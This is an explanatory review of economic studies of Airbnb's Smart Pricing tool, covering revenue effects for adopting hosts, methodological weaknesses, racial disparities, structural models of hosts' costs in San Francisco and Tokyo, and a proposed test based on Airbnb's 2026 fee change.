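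The price and booking data came from AirDNA, a company that tracks short-term rentals. After December 2015, AirDNA could see that a night was unavailable but not whether a guest had booked it or the host had blocked it, so it used a machine-learning model to tell the two apart. AirDNA says the model's error is under 5%, but the researchers could not check this figure.

They calculated daily revenue as the average nightly price times the share of available nights that guests booked. This is exact for a host who charges the same price every night, but it can be wrong when prices vary. Suppose a host asks $150 for Saturday and $90 for Tuesday, and only Saturday sells. The formula gives $120 × 50%, or $60 a night, but the host averaged $75. If only Tuesday sells, the formula still gives $60, but the host averaged $45. Smart Pricing varies prices more than most hosts do, so the error is probably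 larger after adoption than before, and it could go in either direction.

The researchers then used difference-in-differences. Suppose a host's revenue rises from $70 to $80 a day after adoption, while revenue for similar homes without the tool rises from $70 to $74 over the same months. The host would probably have gained $4 without the tool, so its estimated effect is the remaining $6. The researchers made this comparison with a regression across all the homes, adjusting for the season in each city and for changes in things like reviews, photos and minimum stays. They estimated that Smart Pricing raised revenue by $6.40 a day.

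### Hosts who chose the tool

This method assumes that without the tool, adopters' revenue would have moved in step with non-adopters'. The raw data don't fit that assumption, because adopters were already catching up before they switched the tool on. Relative to non-adopters, their daily revenue was about $11 higher in the month before adoption than it had been six months or more earlier. Measured against that last month, the gain from the tool in the raw data was only $0.24 a day, indistinguishable from zero.

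To correct for this, the researchers estimated each host's probability of adopting from 44 characteristics, and gave more weight to hosts whose choice was less likely. An adopter with a 20% probability of adopting counts five times, and a non-adopter with the same probability counts 1.25 times. After weighting, the two groups had similar homes, neighbourhoods and past bookings, and their revenues moved in parallel before adoption. The $6.40 gain comes from this weighted comparison. Two other methods gave smaller gains. Matching adopters with similar non-adopters gave $4.82, and comparing them with a blend of non-adopters that had the same revenue history gave $5.47.

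Weighting balances only what the researchers could observe. A host who decides to take hosting seriously might redecorate and switch on Smart Pricing in the same week, so some of the gain could come from the redecorating. The researchers calculated that the gain could be zero if a hidden difference like this shifted the probability of adopting by 8.3 percentage points, against an average of 19.5%. They consider the result fairly robust by the standards of similar studies. However, the calculation started from an estimated gain of $14.13 a day, more than twice the main estimate of $6.40, so a weaker hidden difference might be enough to cancel out the main estimate.

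Selection also limits which hosts the result describes. On Airbnb's host forum, the researchers found that hosts who liked the tool valued the time it saved, while those who rejected it distrusted Airbnb or thought the prices were too low. The researchers count a host as a user only in months when the tool set the price, so a host who disliked the prices and switched it off after a month contributes only one month of data on users. Those data therefore probably include few of the hosts whom Smart Pricing would have underpriced most.

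### From revenue to profit

The study did not measure profit, but its figures allow a rough calculation. If the price falls by 5.7% and revenue rises by 8.6%, the number of nights sold must rise by about 15% (1.086 ÷ 0.943 = 1.152). Take a host who used to sell 100 nights a year at $100. With the tool, the host sells about 115 nights at $94.30, and revenue rises by $860, from $10,000 to $10,860. That is about $57 for each extra night, well below the price of a night, because the host also gives up $5.70 on each of the 100 nights that would have sold anyway.

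The host's profit therefore rose only if an extra night cost the host less than about 57% of the old price, or 55% after Airbnb's 3% host fee. Airbnb's fees rose by about 8.6% regardless of the host's costs.

The web appendix also gives dollar estimates for two parts of the year. It defines the low season as the three months with the lowest occupancy in each city. The last row of this table is the extra revenue divided by the extra occupancy.

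| Effect of adopting Smart Pricing | Low season | Rest of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly price | −$17.29 | −$6.28 |
| Occupancy | +6.0 percentage points | +7.1 percentage points |
| Revenue per available day | +$4.12 | +$7.47 |
| Revenue per extra night sold | about $69 | about $105 |

Most hosts probably gained from Smart Pricing. A host with costs of $37 a night, Huang's median for San Francisco, would gain about $1.90 a day in the low season and $4.80 a day in the rest of the year. A quarter of listings there have costs above $64 a night. At $64, a host would gain less than 30 cents a day in the low season, in return for hosting almost two more nights a month. Costs in the other six cities may differ, and the gains are averages, so some hosts with ordinary costs will have lost money.

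### Why higher revenue does not rule out underpricing

The gain in revenue leaves this question open, because the study compares the tool's prices with hosts' earlier prices, not with the best prices they could have set. Suppose a host asks $100 every night, and the chance of a booking is 40% on a Tuesday and 90% on a Saturday. The tool cuts both prices to $94, and the chances rise to 58% and 92%. Expected revenue from the two nights rises from $130 to $141. That is 8.5% more revenue from 15% more bookings, almost exactly what the study found. Yet the Saturday cut was a mistake, because keeping that price at $100 would have earned the host about $3.50 more on average, for slightly less work.

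The same averages are also consistent with a reading that favours the tool. If it had cut every price by 5.7%, and bookings had risen by 15% on every kind of night, demand would be very sensitive to price. A host whose costs were below about half the old price would then have earned more from an even deeper cut, and the recommended prices would have been too high for most hosts. Determining which reading is right would require prices and bookings for individual nights, rather than the study's monthly averages, and an estimate of how many guests a different price would have attracted.

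### Bookings taken from the neighbours

Difference-in-differences also assumes that one host's adoption doesn't affect other hosts, but hosts in the same neighbourhood compete for the same guests. If half the hosts on a street adopted, and the tool only moved one booking a month from each non-adopter to an adopter, adopters would gain one booking and non-adopters would lose one. The estimated gain would be two bookings, although hosts as a whole had gained nothing. The adopters' benefit would disappear if every host adopted.

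Zhang and colleagues checked whether the gain was smaller in zip codes where more hosts used the tool. For the busier months of the first year, they estimated that it was about $2.20 a day smaller for every additional 10 percentage points of adoption. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the pattern disappears in the second year.

In the same regression, the revenue of hosts without the tool fell by about $4 a day more in the low season of the first year for every 10 percentage points of adoption in their zip code. Adopters cut their prices most in those months, so they may have been taking their neighbours' guests. But the regression tested many such relationships, and this one could be a coincidence.

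The researchers warn that competition might matter more if more hosts adopted Smart Pricing. By August 2017 the average adoption rate across zip codes in their sample was 13.8%, far below the 40% that Airbnb's Carla Pellicano recalled, so the sample may not represent the conditions most hosts faced.

### The gap between Black and white hosts

The researchers classified hosts' race by running their profile photos through a neural network that was right 92.5% of the time in tests. Before Smart Pricing, Black hosts charged about as much as white hosts with similar homes but earned $12.16 a day less, because guests booked fewer of their nights. The tool then cut prices by similar amounts for both groups. Occupancy rose by 6.4 percentage points for white adopters and by 14 for Black adopters. Rotman Insights Hub, a site run by the business school where one of the researchers teaches, puts the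 resulting revenue gains at $5.22 a day for white adopters and $13.92 for Black adopters. Among adopters, the revenue gap narrowed by 71.3%.

In *Can AI address racial disparity in pricing?*, Mehta attributes the result to differences in demand. Guests are more sensitive to price when the host is Black, perhaps because of racial bias, so a Black host's revenue peaks at a lower price than a white host's would for an equivalent home. Smart Pricing reportedly ignores race, and American law prohibits using race explicitly. The tool therefore sets one price for both, based mostly on white hosts' bookings because there are more of them. If Mehta is right, the recommended price is systematically too high for Black hosts, although nobody intended this and it costs Airbnb commission.

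The racial difference is less certain than the average gain because it rests on only 150 Black adopters. When the researchers matched adopters with similar non-adopters, only 97 Black adopters remained, and the extra benefit for Black hosts fell from $8.70 to $4.90 a day and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the smaller sample. When they used a third method on the full sample, the difference was $7.58 a day and again significant.

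Black hosts were also 41% less likely than white hosts to adopt the tool, and the study reports that the revenue gap between all Black and white hosts, including non-adopters, grew after the launch. Mehta attributes this to the lower adoption, but the other figures do not support that explanation. About 15% of the Black hosts in the sample adopted, compared with about 24% of the white hosts. Multiplying these shares by the gain per adopter gives an average gain of roughly $2.00 a day per Black host and $1.30 per white host. That would have narrowed the gap slightly, so something else must have widened it. Black adopters may have used the tool for fewer months, Black non-adopters may have lost bookings to adopters, or the market may have changed for unrelated reasons.

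Airbnb told Tech Brew (2021) that the number of active American listings using Smart Pricing had grown by more than 50% in three years, and that it planned to examine how use varied by perceived race. Tech Brew also reported calls for the company to open its internal data to independent auditors.

### A planned study of the 2023 pricing tools

A change that reaches every host on a known date avoids some of the problems of voluntary adoption. In *The New Age of Collusion?*, Piao (2023) planned to use Airbnb's 2023 redesign of its pricing tools as such a change. The redesign brought the tools together in the host's calendar and let hosts compare their price with the average for similar homes nearby. Some hosts had early access from 5 March, and the full release followed on 25 May. Piao collected prices in 35 American cities every three months from December 2022. He proposed to compare hosts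 who changed their prices after the release with hosts who could not because guests had already booked all their nights.

The paper lists expected outcomes but contains no results. Its design also has serious weaknesses. Fully booked homes are in unusually high demand, and may be full because they are too cheap. The other group is chosen by whether its hosts changed their prices, which is part of what the comparison is meant to measure. Piao wanted to look for a sudden jump in prices at the release date, but the observations are three months apart, so a jump in March would look the same as the normal rise before summer.

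### Using the 2026 fee change as a test

Airbnb's move to a single host fee offers a better opportunity to test whether recommended prices favour the platform. The test described here is an illustration with its own calculations, not a published study. *Simplifying Airbnb service fees* (Airbnb, 2025) confirms the figures it needs. Under the old split fee, a host who listed a night at $100 received $97 and the guest paid about $115. To receive $97 under the single 15.5% fee, the host has to list the night at about $114.80 ($97 ÷ 0.845).

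This change hardly affects how Airbnb and the host divide the guest's money. At $114.80, the guest pays about the same as before, and the host and Airbnb each receive about the same. The switch should therefore barely change the guest total that is best for the host, or the one that is best for Airbnb. So an investigator can check whether recommended prices rose by about 14.8% and skip the two hardest steps, estimating demand and the host's costs.

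If a recommended price rose by only 10%, to $110, the host would receive $92.95, which is $4.05 less per night. If it did not rise, the host would receive $84.50. In both cases the tool would lower the host's payout per night. This alone would not show that the tool favoured Airbnb, whose own income from the $110 night would fall from about $18 to about $17. Extra bookings might make up the loss for either side.

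A shortfall could also have innocent causes. A host who forgot to raise a Smart Pricing maximum of $110 would never see a recommendation of $114.80. Airbnb's *Pricing basics* lists a tool that adjusts the prices of all a host's listings at once for the new fee, but the tool's description does not mention these limits. A pricing tool that starts from the host's listed price, as the 2018 version did, would recommend too little until the host updated that price. Guests may also react more strongly to a price of $115 in the search results than to $100 with a fee added later, in which case a somewhat lower price could be right.

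The 14.8% increase applies only where the fee is not taxed. In *Single Service Fee*, a thread on Airbnb's host forum, members discuss a listing that Airbnb had automatically repriced at €118. The host received €96.05 instead of the expected €99.71, and one member suggested that VAT on the fee explained the difference. A VAT rate of 20% matches the payout exactly. At that rate, the old host fee becomes 3.6% and the new one 18.6%, so a host must raise the price by about 18.4% to keep the same payout.

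Airbnb moved hosts from the split fee to a single commission in stages, which would let an investigator compare places that had switched with places that had not. Airbnb (2025) announced 27 October 2025 as the first date for hosts who use property management software, and later set 13 April 2026 for those still on the split fee. Hostaway, which sells such software, dates the switch to 25 May 2026 for Peru and South Korea and 22 June for Germany and the UK. The remaining hosts outside the EU had switched by 15 September. O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *Airbnb, new single commission at 15.5%* that the change took effect in the European Economic Area and Switzerland on 13 October. From late June to mid-October, hosts in Germany paid the new fee while most of those in France who set their own prices still paid the old one. The September and October groups matter most for this test because, as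 Ellison notes, they include hosts who rely on Smart Pricing.

Unfortunately, a lot else changed that autumn. On 30 September, Airbnb announced its new dynamic pricing tool and also introduced AI search and a feature for comparing homes, both of which may have changed how guests respond to prices. On 29 October, Vrbo moved to its 12% commission, with a clause that, according to Ellison, required hosts to charge matching rates on every site. A host who lists on both sites might have changed the Airbnb price just because of that clause. Airbnb also paid a 1% rebate on some stays between July and September. Hwang (2026), in the Korean news site Newspim, cited a Bloomberg report of 1 September that Airbnb was cutting host fees to counter direct bookings. Any host whose fee fell below 15.5% would need a smaller price increase.

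The cleanest test would avoid most of these problems by comparing recommendations made the day before the switch and a few days after it for the same future night, such as a Saturday in December. The switch dates have passed, so this now requires recommended prices that hosts saved or archived calendars from homes known to use Smart Pricing. Anyone who buys historical prices instead should check whether the data provider has adjusted them for the fee. PriceLabs is adding Airbnb's commission to its past prices so that they match the new ones, according to its *Airbnb fee structure change*. In data adjusted this way, a tool that had raised prices enough to fully protect hosts' payouts would appear not to have raised them at all.

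## Estimating hosts' best prices with an economic model: San Francisco

The study of adopters could not show what hosts should have charged, because it estimated neither their costs nor how many bookings they would lose by charging more. Huang, a marketing professor at the University of Rochester, estimated both for San Francisco in a paper dated October 2021. Huang first estimated how guests respond to price, then worked out which costs would explain the prices hosts had chosen, and then simulated a tool that sets each listing's price to maximise its revenue.

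### Why most hosts' prices barely move

The data come from Inside Airbnb, a project that copies Airbnb's public calendars about once a month. Huang used 18,054 listings run by 12,856 hosts over 54 months. If a night was open in one month's copy and closed in the next, Huang counted it as sold. A night that a host blocked for a visiting relative therefore counts as a sale, and such nights make guests look less sensitive to price than they are. Airbnb hides the price of a night once somebody books it, so Huang filled in the missing prices from the host's asking prices for other nights.

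This works fairly well because most hosts' prices hardly vary. The median listing had four different prices in a year, and its summer prices were less than half a percent higher. Keeping prices this steady probably loses hosts money, because a night should usually cost more six months ahead, when a guest willing to pay more may still turn up, than in the final week, when the likely alternative is an empty flat.

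Hosts might keep prices flat because changing them is tedious, or because working out the right changes is hard. Huang used a new Airbnb feature to help separate these explanations. Before 2019, hosts had to cut the prices of unsold nights by hand in the calendar. In early 2019 Airbnb introduced "last-minute discounts", which let a host enter a percentage and a number of days once. Airbnb then applies the discount to any night still unsold that many days ahead. If tedium had been the only obstacle, nearly all hosts should now have lowered their prices as the date approached, but the share whose prices fell by more than 1% a month rose only from 36% to 45%. Some hosts may not have heard of the feature, but Airbnb promoted it directly to hosts with six or more listings, and their share rose only from 38% to 46%.

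Huang concludes that about 15% of listings have fully flexible prices, which software probably sets. Another 35% have hosts who understand that prices should change over time but find changing them too much work. The remaining half have hosts who don't change prices as the date of the stay approaches, even when it is easy, and Huang calls them cognitively constrained.

That label may be unfair to some of them. A host who dislikes having strangers arrive at two days' notice, or who expects bargain hunters to be worse guests, has a good reason to ignore last-minute discounts. Huang's model assumes a listing has the same cost every night, however late the booking, so it would wrongly classify this host as one who finds pricing difficult.

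### How guests respond to price

Like Airbnb's economists, Huang had to separate the effect of price from that of busy periods, and used hosts' pricing habits to do it. A host who raises prices for October often also raises the price of a Tuesday in March, because it is easier to enter one price for everything. This is bad pricing, but because the March increase has nothing to do with demand in March, any fall in bookings for that Tuesday shows how guests respond to price.

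The average elasticity is −2.51, meaning that a 1% higher price reduces the chance of selling a night in a given month by about 2.5%. The estimate depends heavily on the method. The same approach gives −2.4 in a simpler regression, but using the price of the same night a month earlier gives only about −0.8. Huang rejects the −0.8 estimate because a host who hears of a conference early will already have raised the price for those nights, so guests will seem not to mind paying more. This is a good argument, and Huang reports that −2.51 agrees with a field experiment on Airbnb prices in San Francisco by Jeziorski and Michelidaki.

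Airbnb is in a much better position to know than outsiders, because it can correct such estimates with its own pricing experiments, as Wu and Schmierer did. If outsiders misjudge how guests respond to price, they will also get the hosts' costs wrong.

### Working back from a price to a cost

The basic idea is easiest to see in a static formula, which simplifies Huang's model. Suppose a host charges p, a booked night costs the host c, and e is the elasticity without its minus sign. Raising the price by 1% earns the host an extra 0.01 × p on each booking, but loses e% of bookings, each worth p − c. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal, so p = e × (p − c), or

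c = p × (1 − 1/e).

The median price in San Francisco was $150. A host who charges that must have a cost of $25 if e is 1.2, about $37 if e is 1.33, and $50 if e is 1.5. A fairly small disagreement about e therefore doubles the estimated cost, which determines how far the tool underprices. In the earlier two-flat example, with the neighbour at $120, a host's best price is $120 plus half the cost, so the tool's price of $120 is too low by $12.50, $18.50 or $25 respectively.

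At an elasticity of 0.8, the formula gives a cost of minus $37.50. A sensible host would then charge more than $150, because a higher price would bring in more money for less work. If Huang had accepted the lower elasticity estimate, the prices hosts chose would not have made sense.

Huang's own figure of 2.51 is the elasticity of bookings in a single month, but a night stays on sale for up to a year. The formula turns 2.51 into a cost of $90, which seems to cause the opposite problem because it counts everything the host gives up by selling the night early, including the chance of selling it to somebody else. Suppose a night is on sale for six months and has a 20% chance of selling in each, or about 74% overall. If a 1% price increase reduces each month's chance by 2.5%, to 19.5%, the overall chance falls only to about 73%, because a later guest often replaces the one put off by the higher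 price. The elasticity for the night as a whole is then about 1.35, which implies a cost of about $39.

Huang doesn't use the static formula. The full model works out how a host would set prices over the twelve months before a stay, taking into account that an unsold night can still sell later. It puts the median cost at $37 a night and finds that a quarter of listings have costs above $64. (Those figures are from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives $38 and $68, and an average of $60.)

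Huang notes that the middle half of these costs equals roughly one and a half to four hours' pay at San Francisco's minimum wage, which sounds about right for cleaning a flat and answering messages. However, hosts charge guests a separate cleaning fee, which Huang's equation for the host's profit leaves out. The estimated cost should therefore be what remains after the fee has paid for the cleaning, and four hours of other work per night is harder to believe. On the other hand, Huang excluded hosts who blocked more than a quarter of the year's nights, about 25% of listings. Many of these hosts probably live in their homes and find guests more of a nuisance than the average host.

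### The problem of hosts who price badly

Huang infers hosts' costs by assuming that they choose prices sensibly, but the paper's main finding is that most hosts don't. If a host's price is a mistake, the cost inferred from it will be wrong too.

Huang tries to avoid this by allowing for certain kinds of bad pricing in the model. He sorted the listings into 150 groups and estimated the cost and the pricing limits that best reproduced each group's prices. Some hosts in the model can change a price only in some months. Others can set only a few different prices per quarter and cannot change them as the date approaches. The 2019 feature helps to tell these hosts apart, because a host who had only lacked the time to adjust prices should start giving last-minute discounts. After accounting for these limits, Huang attributes the rest of the price level to cost. The model can therefore include a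 host who charges $150 every night of the year without assuming, as a simpler model would, that demand is the same every night.

Within those limits, every host in the model still picks the most profitable price. A host with five prices a year sets the best five, and a host with one sets the best single price. Hosts in the model can therefore vary their prices too little, but they can't charge too much or too little in general.

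Real hosts surely make that mistake. In the two-flat example, a host with a cost of $37 does best at $138.50. If the host asks $152 instead, perhaps because a friend charges that much, the host looks exactly like one with a cost of $64 who has chosen the best price. An error of $13.50 in the price becomes an error of $27 in the estimated cost. The host is unlikely to notice the mistake, because it loses only about 91 cents a night.

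If hosts price too high as often as too low, Huang's median may still be about right, although the estimated costs will be more spread out than the real ones. If most hosts ask too much, the method overstates their costs and makes a revenue-maximising tool look worse for them than it is. Sellers suspect that the tool favours the platform, and the platform usually replies that hosts overprice their homes. Both explanations predict that hosts will charge more than the tool recommends, so prices alone cannot distinguish between them.

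The differences in estimated costs between hosts are somewhat reassuring. Other things being equal, estimated costs are about $6 lower for hosts who let guests book instantly and about $9 lower for those who reply within a day, which makes sense if the estimates reflect how much trouble hosting is. It is less clear why they are $10 higher for hosts with flexible cancellation policies. A better check would be to ask some of these hosts what a night costs them, or the least they would accept for one, and compare their answers with the estimates.

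### A simulated tool that maximises revenue

With demand and costs estimated, Huang simulated the San Francisco market from May 2015 to December 2017 under different ways of setting prices. In one simulation, every listing must use a tool that maximises that listing's revenue. In another, hosts set their own prices without any of the difficulties described above. The last row of the table shows Huang's proposed remedy.

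| How prices are set | Median price in the last month before the stay | Median occupancy | Median host profit per quarter | Platform revenue compared with actual pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts, as they actually price | $134 | 73% | $2,350 | – |
| Hosts, without pricing difficulties | $120 | 77% | $2,440 | +2.5% |
| Compulsory tool that maximises each listing's revenue | $99 | 90% | $2,160 | +1.7% |
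| Platform sets the variation, host sets the level | $118 | 79% | $2,420 | +2.5% |

Under the compulsory tool, prices fall by 26%, and 56% of hosts lose more than 1% of their profit. A quarter lose at least 19%, and 8% would be better off leaving Airbnb. But 31% of hosts gain more than 1%, because the tool also corrects their flat prices. Guests benefit most, because they pay less and can afford more homes.

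Only part of the 26% is underpricing, because hosts who priced well would charge about 10% less in the last month. The tool's prices are 18% below what those hosts would charge. Even 18% is a slight overestimate of the underpricing, because a host's best price is lower when the neighbours all charge $99 than when they charge $120.

The profit percentages depend on another inferred number, the fixed cost of keeping a home on Airbnb. Huang estimates this cost at $5,540 a month on average, but a home with the median price and occupancy brings in only about $3,300 a month. The estimate probably covers a quarter, not a month. Because Huang subtracts the fixed cost to calculate profit, a modest loss can be a large percentage of the profit that remains. Median profit falls by $190 a quarter, or about $2 a day.

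These results support the sellers' suspicion less than they appear to. The tool in the simulation prices below the host's best price because Huang assumed that it maximises revenue and estimated that hosts have costs. Together, the assumption and the estimate guarantee that the tool's price will be lower, so the data determine only the size of the gap. *Costly Price Adjustment and Automated Pricing*, a 2019 paper on New York by Qi Pan and Wen Wang, shows how much the result depends on hosts' costs. According to Huang, its hosts maximise revenue, which amounts to assuming that hosting costs them nothing. Under that assumption, hosts and the platform have no conflict over price, and automated pricing raises hosts' revenue by 3.9% and the platform's by 4.8%.

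The assumption about the tool is just as important. Hanazawa, who studied Tokyo, predicts higher prices if Airbnb maximises its total commission. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) supports Huang on this point, describing Airbnb's suggestions as an attempt to serve each host's "individual objectives" and not those of a central planner. But a host's objective could be revenue or profit, and Huang's result holds only if it is revenue.

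Huang had no access to Smart Pricing, and the simulated tool differs from the published one. Huang describes Smart Pricing as estimating demand and then solving for the price that maximises revenue. Airbnb's engineers had abandoned that method by 2018 for a rule that starts from the host's own price. That rule would recommend a higher price than the simulated tool would for a host with high costs who asks for a high price. The hosts who lose most in the simulation could also switch Smart Pricing off.

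The last column of the table shows that the tool raises Airbnb's revenue by 1.7% in Huang's simulation, but that revenue would rise by 2.5% if hosts priced well for themselves. This is probably because the tool makes hosts undercut each other, as in the two-flat example, and drives some of them away. The difference is less than one percentage point, and small errors in the estimates could reverse it. Still, the prices that suit hosts suit Airbnb at least about as well as the tool's low prices do, which weakens the case that Airbnb would impose such a tool out of self-interest.

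### Letting the host set the level

Huang proposes to divide the decision between the two sides according to what each knows. Airbnb, which can judge demand, would announce an adjustment for every night, and the host, who knows the cost, would choose one base price per quarter:

price = base price × (1 + adjustment).

For example, if Airbnb announces a 30% increase for one night and a 10% reduction for another, a host who chooses a base price of $130 charges $169 and $117. A host who finds guests more trouble might choose $150 and charge $195 and $135. In the simulation, 62% of hosts gain more than 1% compared with actual pricing, 9% lose more than 1%, and almost none leave.

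An "ideal" calendar that made every price change effortless, but left the decisions to the host, would raise the median profit by much less, just 1.3%. Half the hosts would still not know what prices to set.

Huang writes on his business school's blog that the split would completely eliminate hosts' pricing difficulties. The paper says it would eliminate almost all of them, and even this depends on favourable assumptions. Huang derived the adjustments from the prices that hosts would set if they priced perfectly, which depend on their estimated costs. Airbnb would have to calculate the adjustments without knowing those costs. The simulation also assumes, as the cost estimates do, that hosts choose the best base price. A host who charges too much today might continue to do so, even if the adjustments improved how the price varied over time.

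Huang also assumes in the simulation that Airbnb commits to adjustments that serve the hosts, so the results don't show what would happen if Airbnb chose them in its own interest. A platform that wanted lower prices could lower every adjustment by 10%. Hosts who noticed could restore their original prices by raising their base price by about 11%. If the platform lowered the adjustments for only some nights, hosts could not undo the change with a single base price.

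Even so, this protection is more promising than Smart Pricing's minimum price, because a host with high costs can raise the price of every night.

### Why few hosts use the tool

In Huang's simulation, most hosts would lose from using Smart Pricing, a result Huang presents as consistent with their reluctance to use it. *The Challenges of Deploying an Algorithmic Pricing Tool* (Foroughifar, 2025) finds instead that hosts avoid the tool mainly because they expect it to perform worse than it does. Foroughifar wrote the working paper with Nitin Mehta, one of the researchers behind the study of adopters.

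Foroughifar and Mehta start by observing that few hosts adopted the tool, and that the hosts Airbnb most wanted to help, those who rarely changed their prices, were especially unlikely to. (Carla Pellicano recalled a less discouraging figure, 40%, to Upstatement.) Foroughifar and Mehta built a structural model of the decision to adopt, in which the possible obstacles were the effort of adopting, pessimism about the tool before trying it, and real faults in its prices.

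Each obstacle should affect hosts' behaviour differently. If the obstacle is the effort of switching the tool on, hosts who do so should leave it on. If hosts are pessimistic about the tool, those who try it should find that it works better than they expected. If its prices are bad, hosts should try it and then drop it. Foroughifar and Mehta estimate that pessimism matters most, and that it is strongest among hosts who rarely changed their prices. They conclude that both Airbnb and its hosts would benefit if the company taught hosts how well the tool performs.

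They agree with Huang that the tool also works less well because Airbnb doesn't know hosts' costs, and find that retraining Smart Pricing with their estimates of those costs could substantially increase profits for both Airbnb and hosts. Their March 2025 summary gives the direction of these results but not their size. According to Foroughifar's CV, the journal *Marketing Science* has asked for a revised version.

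Airbnb's gain is surprising because, if the tool already maximised revenue, taking hosts' costs into account would raise prices and reduce both the revenue from each listing and Airbnb's commission. One explanation is that better prices would persuade more hosts to use the tool, and Airbnb earns more when a host switches from one price all year to well-timed prices. It may also be that the current tool doesn't maximise revenue, as the 2018 paper suggests, or that its low prices make neighbouring hosts compete with each other on price. Whichever explanation is right, both studies suggest that Airbnb loses money by ignoring hosts' costs. That fits better with Airbnb lacking information than with it knowingly taking money from its hosts.

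Their disagreement about hosts' judgement is harder to settle, because it again depends on costs that nobody has observed. One host in the two-flat example asks $152 and refuses $120. If a booked night costs this host $64, the refusal is wise, since accepting would lose about $5.10 a night. A researcher who put the cost at $20 would calculate that accepting gains $1.90 a night, and would blame the refusal on pessimism. Foroughifar and Mehta's costs, like Huang's, are estimates from a structural model, and the retrained tool that raises everyone's profits has only been simulated. Airbnb could test it on real listings by asking a random group of hosts what a night costs them, feeding the answers into Smart Pricing, and checking whether more of them keep it switched on than other hosts do.

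## Scraping public listings: Tokyo

Huang's simulated tool maximised each listing's revenue, so it set prices below those hosts would have chosen. In a 2025 study of Tokyo, Kaede Hanazawa starts with the same kind of tool and asks what would change if Airbnb made it maximise the company's total commission instead. All the data came from public Airbnb and Booking.com pages, which Hanazawa scraped for Tokyo's 23 wards between March and July 2024, recording prices and vacancies one month before check-in. Only about 17% of Airbnb reviews in Tokyo were in Japanese, so Hanazawa used Booking.com, a site that foreign visitors use, for data on competing hotels.

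### Guessing which hosts used the tool

Listings do not show whether Smart Pricing set the price, so Hanazawa counted hosts as Smart Pricing users if their listing was cheap and its price changed daily. Both conditions held for 16.7% of hosts.

The first condition excludes only about 3% of the Airbnb observations. Hanazawa sorted all the flats and hotel rooms into five price groups and treated the two lowest as cheap, which included everything up to about ¥73,400 a night, then roughly $470. The guess therefore depends almost entirely on daily price changes, which rival software also produces. The rule also misses some real users. If a host's minimum is higher than any price the tool would choose, the listing stays at that minimum every night and looks like one whose host never changes the price.

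Such mistakes matter because the model lets Airbnb control only the prices of supposed users. If many of them use PriceLabs instead, the simulation gives Airbnb control over prices it does not set and probably exaggerates what the company could gain. Failing to identify real users has the opposite effect, and scraped data cannot show which error is larger.

### How the model works

In the model, each guest chooses one of the rooms in the data or none of them. The choice depends on price, beds, reviews, ratings, and whether the room is on Airbnb or in a hotel. Guests differ in how much they dislike high prices. The model also groups similar rooms, so a guest who misses out on a cheap Airbnb flat is more likely to take another cheap Airbnb flat than a suite in a luxury hotel.

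Rooms that guests like tend to cost more, which can hide the effect of price on demand. Hanazawa therefore relied on differences in competition. A flat with many close substitutes has to be priced lower than one with few, for reasons unrelated to its appeal.

Hotels and hosts without the tool each choose their most profitable price given everyone else's. Hanazawa inferred their costs from their prices, much as Huang did, and set Smart Pricing users' costs to zero because the tool ignores costs. In the first scenario, the tool maximises each user's revenue. In the second, Airbnb sets all the users' prices together and also takes into account its commission from hosts who set their own prices.

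The two-flat example shows what to expect when one host uses the tool and the other, who has costs of $37, sets a price alone. If the tool maximises its user's revenue, it sets a price of about $123, and the neighbour charges $139. If it maximises the revenue of both flats, it sets a price of about $148, because some of the guests deterred by the higher price book next door, and the neighbour goes up to $143. Total revenue rises by 2%, but the user's revenue falls from $75.90 to $73.90 a night, while the neighbour's profit rises from about $52 to $56.

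### What the simulation found

Hanazawa ran the comparison twice. The main version treats hotels as competitors, and the other assumes guests never consider a hotel. The figures are average changes from the first scenario to the second.

| | With hotels | Airbnb only |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of hosts using the tool | +1.5% | +132.4% |
| Prices of other hosts | +13.1% | −1.9% |
| Profits of hosts using the tool | +6.5% | −41.4% |
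| Profits of other hosts | +0.1% | +2.8% |
| Airbnb's commission revenue | +37.73% | +50.17% |
| Guests' surplus | −5.08% | −11.93% |
| Social welfare | −5.08% | −11.94% |

Guests' surplus is the difference between what a stay is worth to guests and what they pay. Social welfare is that surplus plus the profits of hosts and hotels. In the main version, guests lose about ¥112,000 per ward per day and hosts and hotels gain only about ¥3,300, so welfare falls by almost as much as guests' surplus. Hanazawa projects an annual loss of about ¥968 million, or 14.9% of what visitors spend on holiday rentals in Tokyo.

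The decimal places make these numbers look much more reliable than they are. In the two-flat example, the price set by the tool rises most and the neighbour's price rises a little in response. In the main version the averages are the other way round, with rises of 1.5% for users and 13.1% for everyone else. The 1.5% average also includes enormous changes in both directions. One user's price rises by 150% and another's falls by 156%, which would make it negative. If the starting prices maximised each user's revenue, Airbnb would have little reason to cut any of them. Either those prices didn't fit the model's assumption, or the calculation failed in some markets.

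The estimated costs are also implausible, averaging minus ¥8,000 per booked night for hosts without the tool. Hanazawa attributes this to the assumption that each extra booking costs the same. But the formula used for San Francisco gives a negative cost whenever the elasticity is below 1, and at Tokyo's average Airbnb price, minus ¥8,000 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.75. If guests respond so little to price, almost any increase looks profitable, whether the host or the platform sets it.

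The Airbnb-only version has a worse problem, which is that about 43% of its simulated guests would rather pay more for an identical room. This happens because the estimated dislike of high prices varies so widely among guests. It is probably why the tool's prices more than double, and it is a good reason to ignore that column.

The 37.73% rise in commission depends on the averaging method. Hanazawa calculated the percentage change for each ward on each day, then averaged the results, which ranged from −98% to +3,000%. The increase in average commission is about 29%. Even that is hard to reconcile with the 6.5% profit gain for the model's users, because they have no costs and commission is a fixed share of hosts' revenue.

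Two further choices probably make Airbnb's incentive look too strong. The simulation lets the tool set any price, although real hosts set a maximum. Hanazawa also dropped every room with a market share below 0.5%, because such rooms made the estimation fail. That left only 9,194 of the 54,988 Airbnb observations. About two in five of the remaining hosts count as users of the tool, compared with 16.7% before the cut, and the simulated price rises grow with the number of users.

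### An incentive, not evidence of conduct

Hanazawa's Tokyo study assumed that Airbnb's pricing tool currently maximises each user's revenue, then simulated a tool that maximises Airbnb's total commission. The results therefore estimate how much Airbnb might gain in the short run by switching, and do not show that it has ever done so. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* contains the only direct statement about the tool's real objective, which is closer to Hanazawa's assumption. Hanazawa also points out that reducing some hosts' profits might drive them off the platform, which would weaken Airbnb's incentive to switch over time.

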